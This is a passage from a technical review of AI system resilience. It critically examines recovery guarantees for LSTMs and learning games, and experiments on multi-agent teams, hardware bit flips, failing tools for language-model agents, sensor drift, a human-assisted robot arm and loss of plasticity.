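Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee of recovery for long short-term memory (LSTM) networks in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*. An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. The memory consists of two lists of numbers, the cell state and the hidden state, and learned "gates" control how much the network keeps, adds and outputs at each step. Engineers use LSTMs to predict how a machine will respond to its controls. Because the network carries its memory forward, a short burst of false sensor readings can distort its predictions long after the sensor has returned to normal.

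To define recovery time, Yoshihara and colleagues compare two runs of the same network. The runs start with the same memory, and their inputs differ for a while because one run contains an anomaly. From time t₀ onwards, the inputs are identical. The recovery time is the shortest time after t₀ from which the two outputs stay within a tolerance e of each other for good. If that never happens, the recovery time is infinite.

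Suppose the tolerance e is 0.1 and the outputs differ by 0.80, 0.30, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.05 on successive steps from t₀, and by less after that. The recovery time is four steps, because the difference rises above the tolerance again on the third step. Under the STL definition, the system would have recovered after two steps, but with poor durability.

The proof relies on a property called incremental input-to-state stability. Let s₁ and s₂ be the memories in two runs. The network has this property if

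‖s₁(t) − s₂(t)‖ ≤ b(‖s₁(0) − s₂(0)‖, t) + g(largest input difference so far),

where ‖·‖ measures the size of a difference. The function b shrinks to zero as time passes, so the starting memory matters less and less. The function g is zero when the inputs are the same and grows with the difference between them. If the clock restarts at t₀, when the anomaly has ended, the inputs are identical and g drops out. Only b remains, and it shrinks to zero.

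To find out whether a particular LSTM has the property, Yoshihara and colleagues calculate a 2 × 2 matrix A from its weights (one matrix per layer, if it has several). Let d_c and d_h be the sizes of the differences in the cell state and the hidden state. Once the inputs agree,

(d_c, d_h) at step t+1 ≤ A · (d_c, d_h) at step t.

After t steps, the starting difference has been multiplied by A at most t times. If A were the single number 0.9, a difference of 1 would shrink to 0.9, then 0.81, and would be below 0.1 after 22 steps. For a matrix, the corresponding number is the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If it is below one, repeated multiplication by A eventually shrinks any difference toward zero.

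The difference can still grow at first. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5. If the two runs start with the same cell state and a difference of 1 in the hidden state, the bound on the cell-state difference is 2, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.625 over the next five steps. The full bound therefore includes an extra factor for this temporary growth.

Nobody knows in advance how badly an anomaly will distort the memory, so Yoshihara and colleagues assume the worst. The gates keep the memory within a range that they can calculate from the weights and the permitted range of inputs. This gives the largest possible difference D between two memories. If U is the matrix that turns the hidden state into an output, the recovery time is at most the first t after which

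b(D, t) ≤ e / ‖U‖

holds permanently. The calculation requires no test data, and the bound covers every temporary anomaly within the permitted range of inputs. Earlier work had proved that LSTMs of this kind return to normal, but not how long they take.

### How tight the bound is, and what it costs

Yoshihara and colleagues tightened the bound by repeatedly calculating the memory's range, which becomes narrower each time. They tried this on 20 tiny networks, each with random weights and a single memory unit. Twenty repetitions reduced the spectral radius by 32% on average and brought it below one for all 20 networks. The bounds also moved closer to the measured recovery times, though part of that improvement may come from replacing infinite bounds with 100 when calculating the averages. The repetitions helped much less in a second experiment, with a larger network.

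In that experiment, an LSTM with 22 memory units predicted the water levels in two connected tanks. Yoshihara and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = prediction error + λ · max(ρ(A) − 1 + ε, 0),

where ρ(A) is the spectral radius and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty disappears once the radius is at or below 1 − ε. As they raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5, recovery tended to become faster and predictions less accurate.

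They also compared a network trained with ε = 0.05 to an ordinary one and to networks trained on data containing random pulses. The test anomaly raised both water-level readings, which are on a scale from 0 to 10, by 1, 5 or 9 units for about ten steps. The table shows results for the smallest and largest anomalies. Of the networks trained on pulses, it includes only the one trained on the strongest.

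| Measure | Ordinary training | Training with pulses | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Recovery time, anomaly of 1 | 21.31 | 4.49 | 0.86 |
| Recovery time, anomaly of 9 | 24.39 | 4.90 | 1.04 |
| Proven limit on recovery time | None | None | 19.32 |
| Largest deviation, anomaly of 1 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Largest deviation, anomaly of 9 | 1.23 | 5.88 | 2.80 |

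The penalised network recovered more than 20 times as fast as the ordinary one, but its average error was about 40% higher. The proven upper bound on its recovery time was roughly 20 times the recovery times in the test. Some of that gap may arise because the test covered only three anomalies, while the bound covers the worst possible one. Still, an engineer who needed recovery within five time units could not use this bound to prove it, even though the network recovered in about one in the test.

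Another drawback of the penalty is that it weakened absorption, even though it improved recovery. The anomaly of 1 moved the penalised network's output by up to 0.21, compared with 0.03 for the ordinary network, and the anomaly of 9 moved it more than twice as far. Yoshihara and colleagues explain that they did not train for resistance to noise, and suggest that an explicit formula for g could help. Their conclusion that the method is better for ensuring resilience "under any noise conditions" is fair only if resilience means recovery.

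A spectral radius below one is sufficient for recovery but not necessary. The ordinary network's calculated radius was about 150 billion, so it had no guarantee of recovery, yet it recovered from all three anomalies. A network that fails the condition may still be able to recover, but engineers would have to establish this in some other way.

The guarantee also limits what a network can remember. It applies to false and genuine readings alike, so a network that provably forgets every anomaly within 20 steps also forgets everything else in that time, up to the tolerance e. This matters little for water tanks, where the current readings are nearly enough to predict the next ones, but it would matter for a car that has to remember a cyclist hidden behind a parked bus. Yoshihara and colleagues expect their networks to be less accurate and the bound to be looser on tasks that need a long memory.

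### Systems that keep learning

An LSTM's memory changes while it runs, but its weights stay fixed. Farooq and Zhu (2026), in *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks*, instead treat resilience as a property of the learning process itself. They model a communication network as a game between an attacker, who might flood it with traffic, and a defender, who might move work to other servers. Both sides keep learning. The defender's policy π, which gives the probability of each action, changes according to

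π_{k+1} = π_k + λ_k (F_k + M_k),

where λ_k is the learning rate at update k, F_k is the correction from the learning rule and M_k is random noise. The attacker's policy changes in the same way.

Farooq and Zhu express recovery with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that works like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the height keeps falling, the ball must approach the bottom, and nobody has to calculate its exact path. They suppose that there is a function L of the two policies, never negative, such that

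dL/dt ≤ −a(ℓ − ℓ̄),

where ℓ is the current loss of service, ℓ̄ is the highest acceptable loss and a is a positive constant. Whenever the loss is too high, L has to fall. Adding up both sides over a period T shows that the average loss is at most ℓ̄ + L(0)/(aT), where L(0) is the value of L at the start. If L(0) is 10 and a is 0.5, the average over 100 hours can exceed the acceptable level by at most 0.2. This does not limit how high the loss can rise in any one hour.

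The weak point is the assumption that L exists. Farooq and Zhu do not construct such a function for a real network, and they acknowledge that learning can cycle or diverge even when the game has an equilibrium (a pair of policies that neither side would gain by changing alone). *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) gives a case in which the equilibrium is unique but unstable, and the learning algorithm oscillates persistently instead of reaching it. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) shows that players will converge to an equilibrium if it meets a certain stability condition and they start close enough to it. Without that condition, some learning rules cannot reduce their error below a certain level, whatever the learning rate. Engineers would therefore have to prove that the Lyapunov condition holds for their particular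 learning system.

The convergence theory that Farooq and Zhu use also requires the learning rate to shrink towards zero, so a system that has to stay resilient for fifteen years would recover more and more slowly as it aged. Suppose the rate at update k is 1/k, and correcting for a sudden change takes updates whose rates add up to 1. The correction would take about 170 updates if the change came after update 100, and about 17,000 if it came after update 10,000. A constant rate would keep the system responsive, but random noise would then keep disturbing its policy, and the proof would no longer apply in this form.

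### Lasting drift and changing weights

The LSTM guarantee covers only disturbances that end, because its definition of recovery compares two runs whose inputs become identical at time t₀. Under lasting drift, the inputs never become identical. The definition also compares the two runs' outputs with each other, not with the correct answer. A network that always gives the same output therefore has a recovery time of zero, and one whose training data is out of date can quickly return to outputs that are now wrong.

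Some proofs cover disturbances that never end, provided they stay small. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) defines resilience as the largest ε such that the system still meets its STL requirement under every disturbance of size up to ε. Suppose a system starts at x = 0 and follows dx/dt = −x + d, where d is the disturbance. If d never exceeds ε in size, neither does x, so the system meets a requirement that x always stay between −1 and 1 for any ε up to 1. This guarantees that the system absorbs the disturbance, assuming its own dynamics stay the same. The guarantee could cover a steady crosswind on a car, but not a change in what the car's detector ought to recognise.

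The LSTM bound applies only to the weights from which engineers calculated it, so a flipped bit or retraining can invalidate it. Since the calculation needs no data, an operator could repeat it for every new version and reject any version whose bound on recovery time is too long. That would guarantee recovery from temporary anomalies between updates, but not that the next update will make the network more accurate. The guarantee is also no evidence that the network can adapt, since it requires an anomaly's effect on the network's memory to fade.

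None of these results proves that a network retraining under lasting drift will return to acceptable performance by a deadline. The guarantees in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* cover changing weights, but they concern poisoned data. A comparable proof for drift would need a limit on how fast the right answers change and some assurance that correct labels arrive quickly enough for the model to keep up.

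## Experiments on models that do not learn after deployment

Engineers can prove recovery only for models simple enough to analyse, but they can run experiments on almost any system. If the weights stay fixed after training, experiments can show how well the system absorbs a disturbance and recovers from it. Any adaptation would have to come from somewhere other than the weights.

### Teams trained to cooperate

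*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 tests on teams of software agents. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, each agent sees part of a situation and chooses an action, and the team receives a shared reward. Training adjusts the team's policy π, the rule that turns observations into actions, by trial and error to raise the total reward.

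The teams worked in four simulated environments: pairs of robotic hands, swarms of small drones, road traffic and voltage control in power grids. The first two model real robots, and the other two use real traffic and grid data.

Li and colleagues define robustness as the expected return (the average total reward) while a disturbance acts:

J_robust(π) = E over u, s₀ of [Σ γ^t r_t], with u active.

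Resilience is the expected return from the state in which the disturbance left the team, once the disturbance has stopped:

J_resilience(π) = E over u, s_u of [Σ γ^t r_t], with u over.

Here E is an average, u is a disturbance, s₀ is a normal starting state and s_u is the disturbed one. The reward at step t is r_t, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the second formula, t counts from the end of the disturbance.

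Suppose, ignoring γ, that a drone earns one point for each step it spends at its target over ten steps. In a steady wind it holds its position for six steps, so its robustness is 6. When the wind drops, it takes three steps to return and stays for the other seven, so its resilience is 7. A second drone that holds its position for nine steps in the wind but never returns once displaced would have a robustness of 9 and a resilience of 0.

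The resilience score depends on more than how well a team recovers. Each team starts its recovery from the state reached in its own run under the disturbance, so a team that absorbs more of the disturbance may start from an easier position. A team that is better at the task will also collect more reward afterwards, even if it takes as long to return to its usual level. The score reflects no adaptation because the policy never changes. A team that meets the same disturbance ten times has the same expected score each time.

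### What carried over and what did not

Li and colleagues trained all their teams without disturbances. Starting from default settings, they varied one of 15 hyperparameters (choices that developers make before training, such as the learning rate) at a time, which gave 34 versions for each of 18 tasks. They trained each version with five random seeds, for a total of 3,060 teams, and tested each team 27 times: once under normal conditions, 13 times during a disturbance and 13 times after it.

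Six of the 13 disturbances falsified what the agents observed, and six altered their actions. These 12 ranged from random noise to attacks trained to do the most damage over time, and each affected either all agents mildly or one agent more severely. The last disturbance changed the simulated world, for instance by making obstacles larger.

Teams that did well under normal conditions also tended to be robust and resilient, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. The paper reports that the weakening correlated with severity at 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. Under severe disturbances, robustness and resilience were only weakly related to each other, which is a good reason to measure them separately.

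Neither property carried over reliably from one kind of disturbance to another. A team that coped with disturbed actions could fail when its observations were wrong, and a team that coped with mild disturbance to every agent could fail when one agent was severely disturbed. Li and colleagues call these cases "uncorrelated", which is a little too strong, because their statistical tests show only that correlations were lower between kinds of disturbance than within them.

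The training algorithm also affected resilience. Teams trained with MADDPG, which adds noise to the agents' actions throughout training, coped better with disturbed actions, while those trained with MAPPO or HAPPO coped better with false observations.

Two cases with pairs of drones show that robustness and resilience do not always occur together. In one, small errors in the drones' observations kept pushing them off their targets, so they got close but could not hold their position. Once the errors stopped, the drones flew to their targets without trouble, so they were resilient but not robust.

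In the other case, the drones reached a shared target despite extra and larger obstacles, with only minor collisions. After the disturbance they started close to the target, and one accelerated too fast, overshot and had to turn back. Both then struggled to settle. They were robust but not resilient, apparently because they had trained from starting points farther away. (The headings in the paper's appendix swap the two labels.) The disturbed state was hard because it was unfamiliar, even though it looks easier than the normal one, so this measure of resilience is partly a test of how well a policy handles new starting points.

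### Gains from tuning alone

In nine of the 18 tasks, changing a single hyperparameter mattered more than changing the algorithm. When Li and colleagues chose the best settings for each task, normal performance rose by 52.60% on average, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%.

These gains are probably overstated, because the same three scores were used to choose the settings and to report the improvement. Early stopping, one of the settings that helped most, keeps whichever saved version of a team has the highest combined score, so it could hardly lower that score. A developer who wanted to use early stopping in this way would also have to run the disturbance tests during training.

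Li and colleagues applied the settings they had already chosen to teams trained with ERNIE, a training method designed for robustness. Robustness rose by 65.83% and resilience by 82.96%. This is stronger evidence because the settings had not been chosen to suit these teams, although the tasks were the same.

Parameter sharing, in which all agents use the same network, is one of the common practices that often did harm. It saves training data, but a shared policy relies on the other agents behaving as it would, which they no longer all do when a disturbance hits one of them. A later analysis of combined settings still favoured sharing for teams of similar agents, so developers would have to test it on their own task.

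### Flipped bits in a planner and a controller

*CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied hardware faults in embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a real or simulated body. Robots often run on batteries, and lowering a chip's voltage saves energy. But it also slows the signals inside the chip, which causes bit errors in some calculations.

Xie and colleagues mainly tested JARVIS-1, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Its planner, a large language model with 7.9 billion weights, divides a task such as making a stone pickaxe into subtasks. Its controller, a network with 61 million weights, then chooses every action. The researchers flipped random bits in the results of both networks' calculations while the agent was playing, and repeated each test at least 100 times. They did not test errors in stored data, which standard error-correcting codes can repair.

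The planner's success rate collapsed when about two bits in 100 million were wrong. The controller's did not collapse until about one bit in 10,000 was wrong, an error rate 5,000 times higher.

Errors in the planner do more damage than errors in the controller partly because the planner runs less often. The controller makes a new decision at every step, so it can correct a bad move at the next one, and several moves are often acceptable anyway. A bad plan can misdirect hundreds of steps. The timing of errors within a subtask mattered for a similar reason. Errors did little damage while the agent was wandering in search of a tree, but they could ruin the subtask once it had to strike the same block repeatedly.

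The other part of the explanation lies inside the networks. A few of the planner's intermediate values are far larger than the rest. The planner regularly rescales its intermediate values using their mean and spread, so one large error can distort all of them. In one example, an error moved the planner's mean from 5.36 to 9.93, whereas an error in the controller moved the spread only from 7.05 to 7.21. A run of the planner also takes about 50 times as much calculation as a run of the controller, so at the same error rate it probably has more flipped bits per decision, which may account for some of the difference.

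Xie and colleagues then set any impossibly large result to zero, a method similar to capping values, which protects other networks from exponent flips. With one bit in 100,000 wrong, this raised the planner's success rate on one task from 0% to 85%. They also transformed the weights to spread the outliers over many values without changing the network's output. With both measures, the agent still completed 86% of attempts at another task when one bit in 100 was wrong.

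*CREATE* defines resilience as the ability to tolerate errors and measures it by plotting performance against the error rate, so it measures absorption. In the main tests, bit flips continued throughout each trial, which left no period afterwards in which to measure recovery. The controller corrected some of its mistakes during the trials, but the success rate does not measure how quickly it did so.

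### Language-model agents with failing tools

A language-model agent carries out a task by calling software tools, for example to search a database or book a flight. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested what happens when a tool fails. Six models worked on 24 simulated tasks in 1,920 trials, and each faulty trial contained one of four faults. A timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter each produced an error message. The fourth fault was a wrong value returned in the correct format.

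Kraishan scored detection by whether the agent's next message treated the result as a problem. A trial counted as a recovery if it ended in exactly the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Agents vary from run to run, so even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time.

| Condition | Treated the result as a problem | Ended in the fault-free state |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
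| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. The figure for wrong values may miss some failures, because the fault changed what the agent read but not the simulated environment. An agent could therefore finish in the correct state and still give the user a false number. The recovery score also includes runs that the fault never disrupted, so it measures absorption as well as recovery.

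Unexpectedly, models that reason at length before answering were 9.3 percentage points less likely than ordinary models from the same families to treat a faulty result as a problem, but 10.4 points more likely to change their next action. Their recovery rate was about the same. An instruction to check every result made no measurable difference in the two models that received it. All six models are older than the current leading ones, so the percentages may differ for newer models.

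Faults that last longer call for different responses. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes episodes in which the agent could succeed by retrying, others in which it had to switch to another tool, and others with no solution, in which it should stop. This variety helps separate good decisions from luck, because an agent that blindly retries looks robust whenever the fault happens to clear. Under frequent faults, performance fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task group, by up to 46.7 points. The episodes with no solution served only for training, because the existing benchmarks give no credit for stopping, so the results cover recovery but not graceful degradation.

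One small model completed 64.3% of shopping-service tasks with working tools and 20.1% with faulty ones. Training on injected faults before deployment raised the completion rate with faulty tools to 26.4%. Without this training, giving the model a written memory of alternative tools, recovery rules and past success rates raised it to 36.9%. Combining the two methods raised it to 40.8%, recovering a little less than half of the drop caused by faulty tools. In another test of training on injected faults, *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, 2025) reported a much larger gain in how often agents recovered, from 23.75% to 89.86%.

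Chen, Nguyen and colleagues kept the system's weights fixed but used a memory that updated its success rates after every episode. This is a borderline case, because the system could adapt if the memory counts as part of it.

Advice can also make agents less likely to succeed. Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, compared guidance on unfinished steps with a neutral reminder to take another turn. The guidance lowered the success rate of GPT-4o mini, an older model, by 8.33 points. In all 20 cases where only the neutral reminder led to success, the tool had refused requests for one or five seconds. The guidance included the sentence "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete", and the agents gave up without trying again. In a separate experiment, guidance lowered the success rate of the newer GPT-6.1 Sol by 7.91 points. A revised version of the guidance did better than the neutral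 reminder, with 161 successes in 192 runs against 142. Recovery instructions therefore need testing, just as models do.

### Faulty messages and faulty colleagues

When several agents work together, faults can arise in the messages they exchange. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 29,000 trials in which messages between agents arrived late, incomplete, altered or not at all. In the simplest arrangement, a worker gathers evidence and passes it to a verifier, which passes it to a decision-maker. A second arrangement, called "flat", adds a direct route from the worker to the decision-maker. In a third, a supervisor delegates to one worker and judges the result.

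The flat arrangement succeeded in 53.0% of trials with faults, and the other two arrangements in about 3%. When the worker's message to the verifier was lost, the direct route raised success by 66.5 percentage points over the simple chain. When the fault came before the two routes divided, the direct route made almost no difference. This pattern follows fairly directly from the design, since a fault after the division blocked one route and left the other open. The comparison with model choice is more informative. Switching to a different language model fixed at most 4.5% of the failed runs, while switching to the flat arrangement fixed at least 19.3%.

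The direct route absorbs the fault, because the evidence still arrives. Zhou and colleagues also tested recovery. The system checked the evidence and fetched it again if any was missing or inconsistent. In the simple chain, this rescued all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first delivery, but none of 18 when it also affected the repeat delivery.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the poor result for supervisors. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and made one agent in each team produce errors. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in chains. But in the hierarchical teams, a higher-level agent compared answers from several colleagues, whereas the supervisor in the 2026 study had only one worker to rely on. Whether the deciding agent has a second,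 independent source matters more than whether a team is labelled hierarchical. *ResMAS* (2026) is consistent with this, as resilience to random agent failures increased with the number of agents and links.

### The limits of injected disturbances

Injecting a disturbance is a good way to establish a cause, because researchers can run the same task with and without it. Repeated fault-free runs are just as important, because without them Kraishan would have blamed timeouts for differences that also appear between fault-free runs. Injection also makes comparisons fair, since every system can face the same fault at the same point, including faults too rare or dangerous to wait for.

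These experiments cannot show how often disturbances happen. Zhou and colleagues found that 80.2% of the runs with faults failed, but this does not measure how often a deployed system fails. Even the averages depend on the mix of faults that researchers choose. On Kraishan's figures, agents would detect about 88% of faults if nine in ten came with an error message, and about 62% if nine in ten were silent. Gupta warns that giving each type of fault equal weight does not estimate how common incidents are.

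An injected fault may also differ from anything that occurs in practice. Zhou and colleagues checked this by disturbing the underlying network as well as the messages. In 36.0% of the runs with a disturbed network, the agents received no visible fault, and damaged data packets never led an agent to accept a corrupted message. An unreliable network is therefore not enough reason to expect corrupted messages, although they can still arise in other ways, for instance in the software that runs the agents. There is stronger evidence that the bit flips in *CREATE* are realistic, because Xie and colleagues repeated a test with error patterns from a detailed circuit simulation and got similar trends.

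These experiments do not cover unforeseen disturbances. The teams that Li and colleagues tested were often robust to false observations but not to disturbed actions, so passing 13 tests is weak evidence that a system will cope with a different kind of disturbance.

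## Experiments on systems that keep learning

If a system keeps learning after deployment, experimenters can test whether it copes better with later disturbances and whether the learning does harm.

### Ageing gas sensors

Chemical sensors drift as their surfaces age or get dirty, so the same gas produces different readings from one year to the next. *Lifelong Self-Adaptation* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2022) uses three years of readings from 16 sensors to simulate a plant that must identify each gas before delivering it. A classifier labels the gas, and an operator periodically checks the labels and corrects mistakes.

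One experiment compared three classifiers over about 13,700 cycles. An offline classifier, which never changed after its initial training, averaged 35% accuracy. An online learner that retrained on the previous batch of data reached 77%, and the same learner with a lifelong-learning loop reached 88%.

Every 20 cycles, the loop compares the latest readings with each type of data it has already processed. If they resemble a known type, it retrains the classifier on up to 1,000 stored examples of that type. If they are new, it sends the operator the five readings with the least certain classifications to check. The plain online learner kept up with the loop at first but gradually fell behind, probably because it relied on recent data. The loop also receives extra labels, which may explain part of its lead. The simulated operator never made a mistake, because its answers were the dataset's own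 labels.

In *RESMETRIC*, Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie (2025) reanalysed this case with a tool that calculates many resilience measures from a performance curve. They added a fourth classifier, an ensemble that also learns within the system's adaptation loop. The ensemble and the lifelong loop scored similarly on how far their accuracy dipped and on recovery. The offline classifier was clearly the worst on these measures, but not on "antifragility".

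They use "antifragility" to mean an improvement in resilience from one disturbance to the next, which is closer to adaptation than to Taleb's idea of gaining from disturbance. Their tool divides the curve into dips and scores each one. The antifragility score is 0 if resilience falls from every dip to the next, between 0 and 1 if it sometimes rises and sometimes falls, and at least 1 if it never falls. The result depends on how the tool finds the dips. One method treats everything between two peaks as a dip, while another fits straight lines to the curve to find its steady stretches.

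| Measure | Offline | Online | Lifelong loop | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.88 | Similar to the loop |
| Accuracy below 80% | Always | Only near the end | Only near the end | Only near the end |
| Antifragility, dips between peaks | Highest | In between | Lowest | In between |
| Antifragility, dips from fitted lines | Highest | 0 | One dip, so no score | 0 |

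The only classifier that could not adapt therefore got the highest score for improvement. This can happen because the score depends on the direction of change, not the level. For example, one classifier's accuracy might fall to 0.30, 0.32 and 0.35 in three successive dips, and another's to 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90. Based on these low points, the first would score above 1 and the second would score 0, although the second is far more useful.

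The offline classifier's weights never changed, so any improvement in its accuracy must have come from the data. It is a useful control because it shows how a model without adaptation handled the same readings. The 53-percentage-point gap between its average accuracy and the lifelong loop's is much better evidence of adaptation than the antifragility score.

### A robot that learns from a person

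CORAL, a robot arm at the research institute Fraunhofer Italia, sorts objects from a conveyor belt into red, green and blue boxes. Its classifier estimates a probability for each colour. If the highest probability is at least 0.38, the arm sorts the object alone. Otherwise a person sorts it, and the classifier learns from the example. The doctoral thesis *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rimawi, 2025) used CORAL to study how such a system recovers and how much energy recovery takes.

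Rimawi measured performance by the share of the last five objects that the robot sorted without help. The lowest share during the steady state, when the robot works mostly alone, becomes the acceptable limit. A disruptive state begins when the share drops below half and then falls to zero. The robot has recovered once the share has stayed at or above the limit for 30 objects, the length of the steady state. The final state starts when someone removes the disturbance.

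On the real robot, the disturbance was switching off the lamp above the belt, which made the colours fade. In simulations, Rimawi either darkened the images or altered their colour histograms, as an attacker might. The baseline was the robot's built-in rule for asking for help. Three other policies decided whether the arm or the person should handle each object during recovery, based on speed, carbon emissions and the demands on the person. One used a weighted sum of these factors, one used a game between two software agents, and one used reinforcement learning.

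| Policy | Share sorted alone during disruption | Recovered with the lamp off | Recovered after the lamp came back on | Length of disruption in simulated darkness (objects) | Length under simulated attack (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in rule | 53% | Yes | Yes | 138 | 65 |
| Weighted sum | 76% | No | No | 122 | 65 |
| Game | 74% | Yes | Yes | 118 | 63 |
| Reinforcement learning | 91% | Yes | No | 115 | 62 |

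The first three columns of results come from one run per policy on the real robot, and the last two are averages over 100 simulated runs. Rimawi ranks reinforcement learning first. It shortened the disruption in the simulations by 17% in darkness and 5% under attack. But on the real robot it never regained a steady state after the lamp came back on, though the built-in rule did.

Reinforcement learning also had the highest emissions. On the real robot, average carbon emissions per action were about two-thirds higher during the disruption than in the steady state. The built-in rule had the lowest emissions in the simulations. The thesis lists its emissions on the real robot as ten times higher than those of the other policies, which looks like a misprint. Rimawi also moved the robot's software from three computers to one, which cut its electricity use over two hours from 0.6 to 0.3 kilowatt-hours.

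A bigger problem is that the share of objects the robot sorted alone does not measure how many reached the right box. A robot that confidently put every object in the wrong box would score perfectly on this measure. With three colours, a classifier with no information would give each a probability of 0.33, so 0.38 is a low threshold for acting alone. The three added policies also penalise requests for help, so their higher shares partly reflect a design that discourages asking. Under the weighted-sum policy, the robot sorted 76% of objects alone but never recovered.

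Repairing the lamp caused a second drop in performance. The classifier had learned to recognise dark objects but had forgotten some of what it knew about bright ones, so the return to normal conditions disrupted it. The problem got worse when Rimawi repeatedly disrupted and repaired the system. A measure of how much performance fluctuated around the acceptable limit was 0.35 in the first period, 0.36 in the second, 1.6 in the third and 1.4 in the fourth. By this measure, repeated disturbance made the robot less resilient. With help from reinforcement learning, the measure never rose above 0.17.

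### Swapping data and models in a factory

A system can also change after deployment by replacing its parts, without learning anything. Zeng, Lourentzou and colleagues (2025), in *FAIR*, tested this on a simulated factory with five machines that print electronic circuits. Neural networks judge from sensor readings whether each circuit meets its specification. The networks run on five small computers near the machines and on a central cloud server. The data came from 95 real samples, which Zeng and colleagues altered in various ways to produce more.

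They introduced seven hazards:

| Part of the system | Hazard | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Failed or contaminated sensors | 0%, 10% or 20% of sensors |
| Data | Noise | Low or high |
| Data | Change in the distribution of inputs | None, low or high |
| Data | Imbalance between faulty and good circuits | 40/60, 25/75 or 10/90 |
| Pipeline | Models that give every item the same answer | 0, 1 or 2 of 3 |
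| Network | Failed computers | 0, 1 or 2 of 5 |
| Network | Overloaded communication channels | 0, 1 or 2 of 5 |

All combinations make 1,458 scenarios. A diagnostic model identified the data and pipeline hazards with F1 scores from 0.70 for noise to 0.95 for models stuck on one answer. Its inputs included each computer's workload and temperature, and the circuit classifiers' accuracy. Measuring this accuracy requires correct labels, so in a real factory someone would first have to test the circuits.

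Zeng and colleagues demonstrated two recoveries. When some of a machine's pipelines began giving the same answer for every item, they replaced them with the pipelines of a similar machine, and the F1 score returned to 90% of its earlier level after 711 seconds. When machine 1's data became corrupted, they substituted data from machine 5, and the score returned to 82% after 665 seconds. Each task takes about 360 seconds and the system records performance only at the end of a task, so both recoveries took about two tasks.

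Using another machine's model is a reasonable repair, but using its data is harder to count as recovery, because a good score on machine 5's circuits does not show which of machine 1's circuits are faulty.

In *Robust Analysis for Resilient AI System*, Wang, Jin and Kang (2025) ran regressions on 14,901 observations from the testbed to find out how the hazards affected performance. They left out failed computers and communication channels because any such failure stopped the system completely, which makes network failure the most damaging hazard in this experiment. For the other five hazards, they show that their method predicts F1 scores and computing times better than two alternatives. They do not publish estimates of each hazard's effect, so it remains unknown which of the five best explains the loss of accuracy.

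Their method limits the influence of unusual observations by giving each one a weight proportional to

exp(−αr²/2),

where r is the prediction error in standard deviations and α controls how strict the method is. With α = 1, an observation one standard deviation from its prediction gets about 1,800 times the weight of one that is four away. This is useful if the unusual observations are measurement errors. In a study of resilience, though, some of them may be the very collapses that engineers need to understand, so they deserve a separate analysis.

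### Training a network to recover quickly

A more direct way to improve recovery is meta-learning, which prepares a model's starting weights for fast later training. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Resilience Optimization of Artificial Intelligence System*, Moskalenko (2023) tested it on a frozen image classifier with small trainable adapters, in a forerunner of the 2024 adapter experiment. After each disturbance, the adapters had 40 training steps and a total of 160 labelled images to restore accuracy. The resilience index was the average accuracy over those steps divided by the accuracy before the disturbance.

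The comparison adapters had trained on the same type of disturbance in the ordinary way or, when the disturbance was a change of task, only on the original task.

| Disturbance | Index after ordinary training | Index after meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Bit flips in 10% of weights | 0.971 | 0.986 |
| Bit flips in 60% of weights | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Weakest attack | 0.965 | 0.981 |
| Strongest attack | 0.821 | 0.897 |
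| New set of classes | 0.933 | 0.981 |

The gain averaged about five percentage points for each type of disturbance and was largest when the disturbance was severe. Standard meta-learning, which prepares a model for new tasks but not for faults or attacks, did slightly worse than ordinary training on disturbances. The gain therefore seems to come from combining meta-learning with practice on disturbances.

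This preparation took 150 rounds, each simulating one or more disturbances followed by 40 steps of adaptation, for a total of at least 6,000 steps before deployment. A variant that optimised the index directly, by trying random changes to the adapters, scored one or two points higher on average but needed 233 rounds. Such small differences deserve little weight, since the paper gives both 0.897 and 0.907 for the same result under the strongest attack.

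The bit flips also did surprisingly little damage. With one random bit flipped in 60% of its weights, the original classifier's accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 75.4%. A network of this type has about 11 million weights. If each takes up 32 bits, about 200,000 of the flips would hit the top exponent bit, which should have made the output useless. Perhaps the experiment stored the weights in a format that makes flips less harmful, but the paper does not specify the format.

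Each test measured recovery from a single disturbance, so a high index shows that the adapters learned quickly once, but not that they would still do so after a hundred disturbances.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Neural networks can become worse at learning as they train, a problem called loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it has already learned. Researchers have known of loss of plasticity for more than twenty years, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Dohare and colleagues brought it wide attention. They found that it tends to appear after long training on changing data, and sooner in smaller networks.

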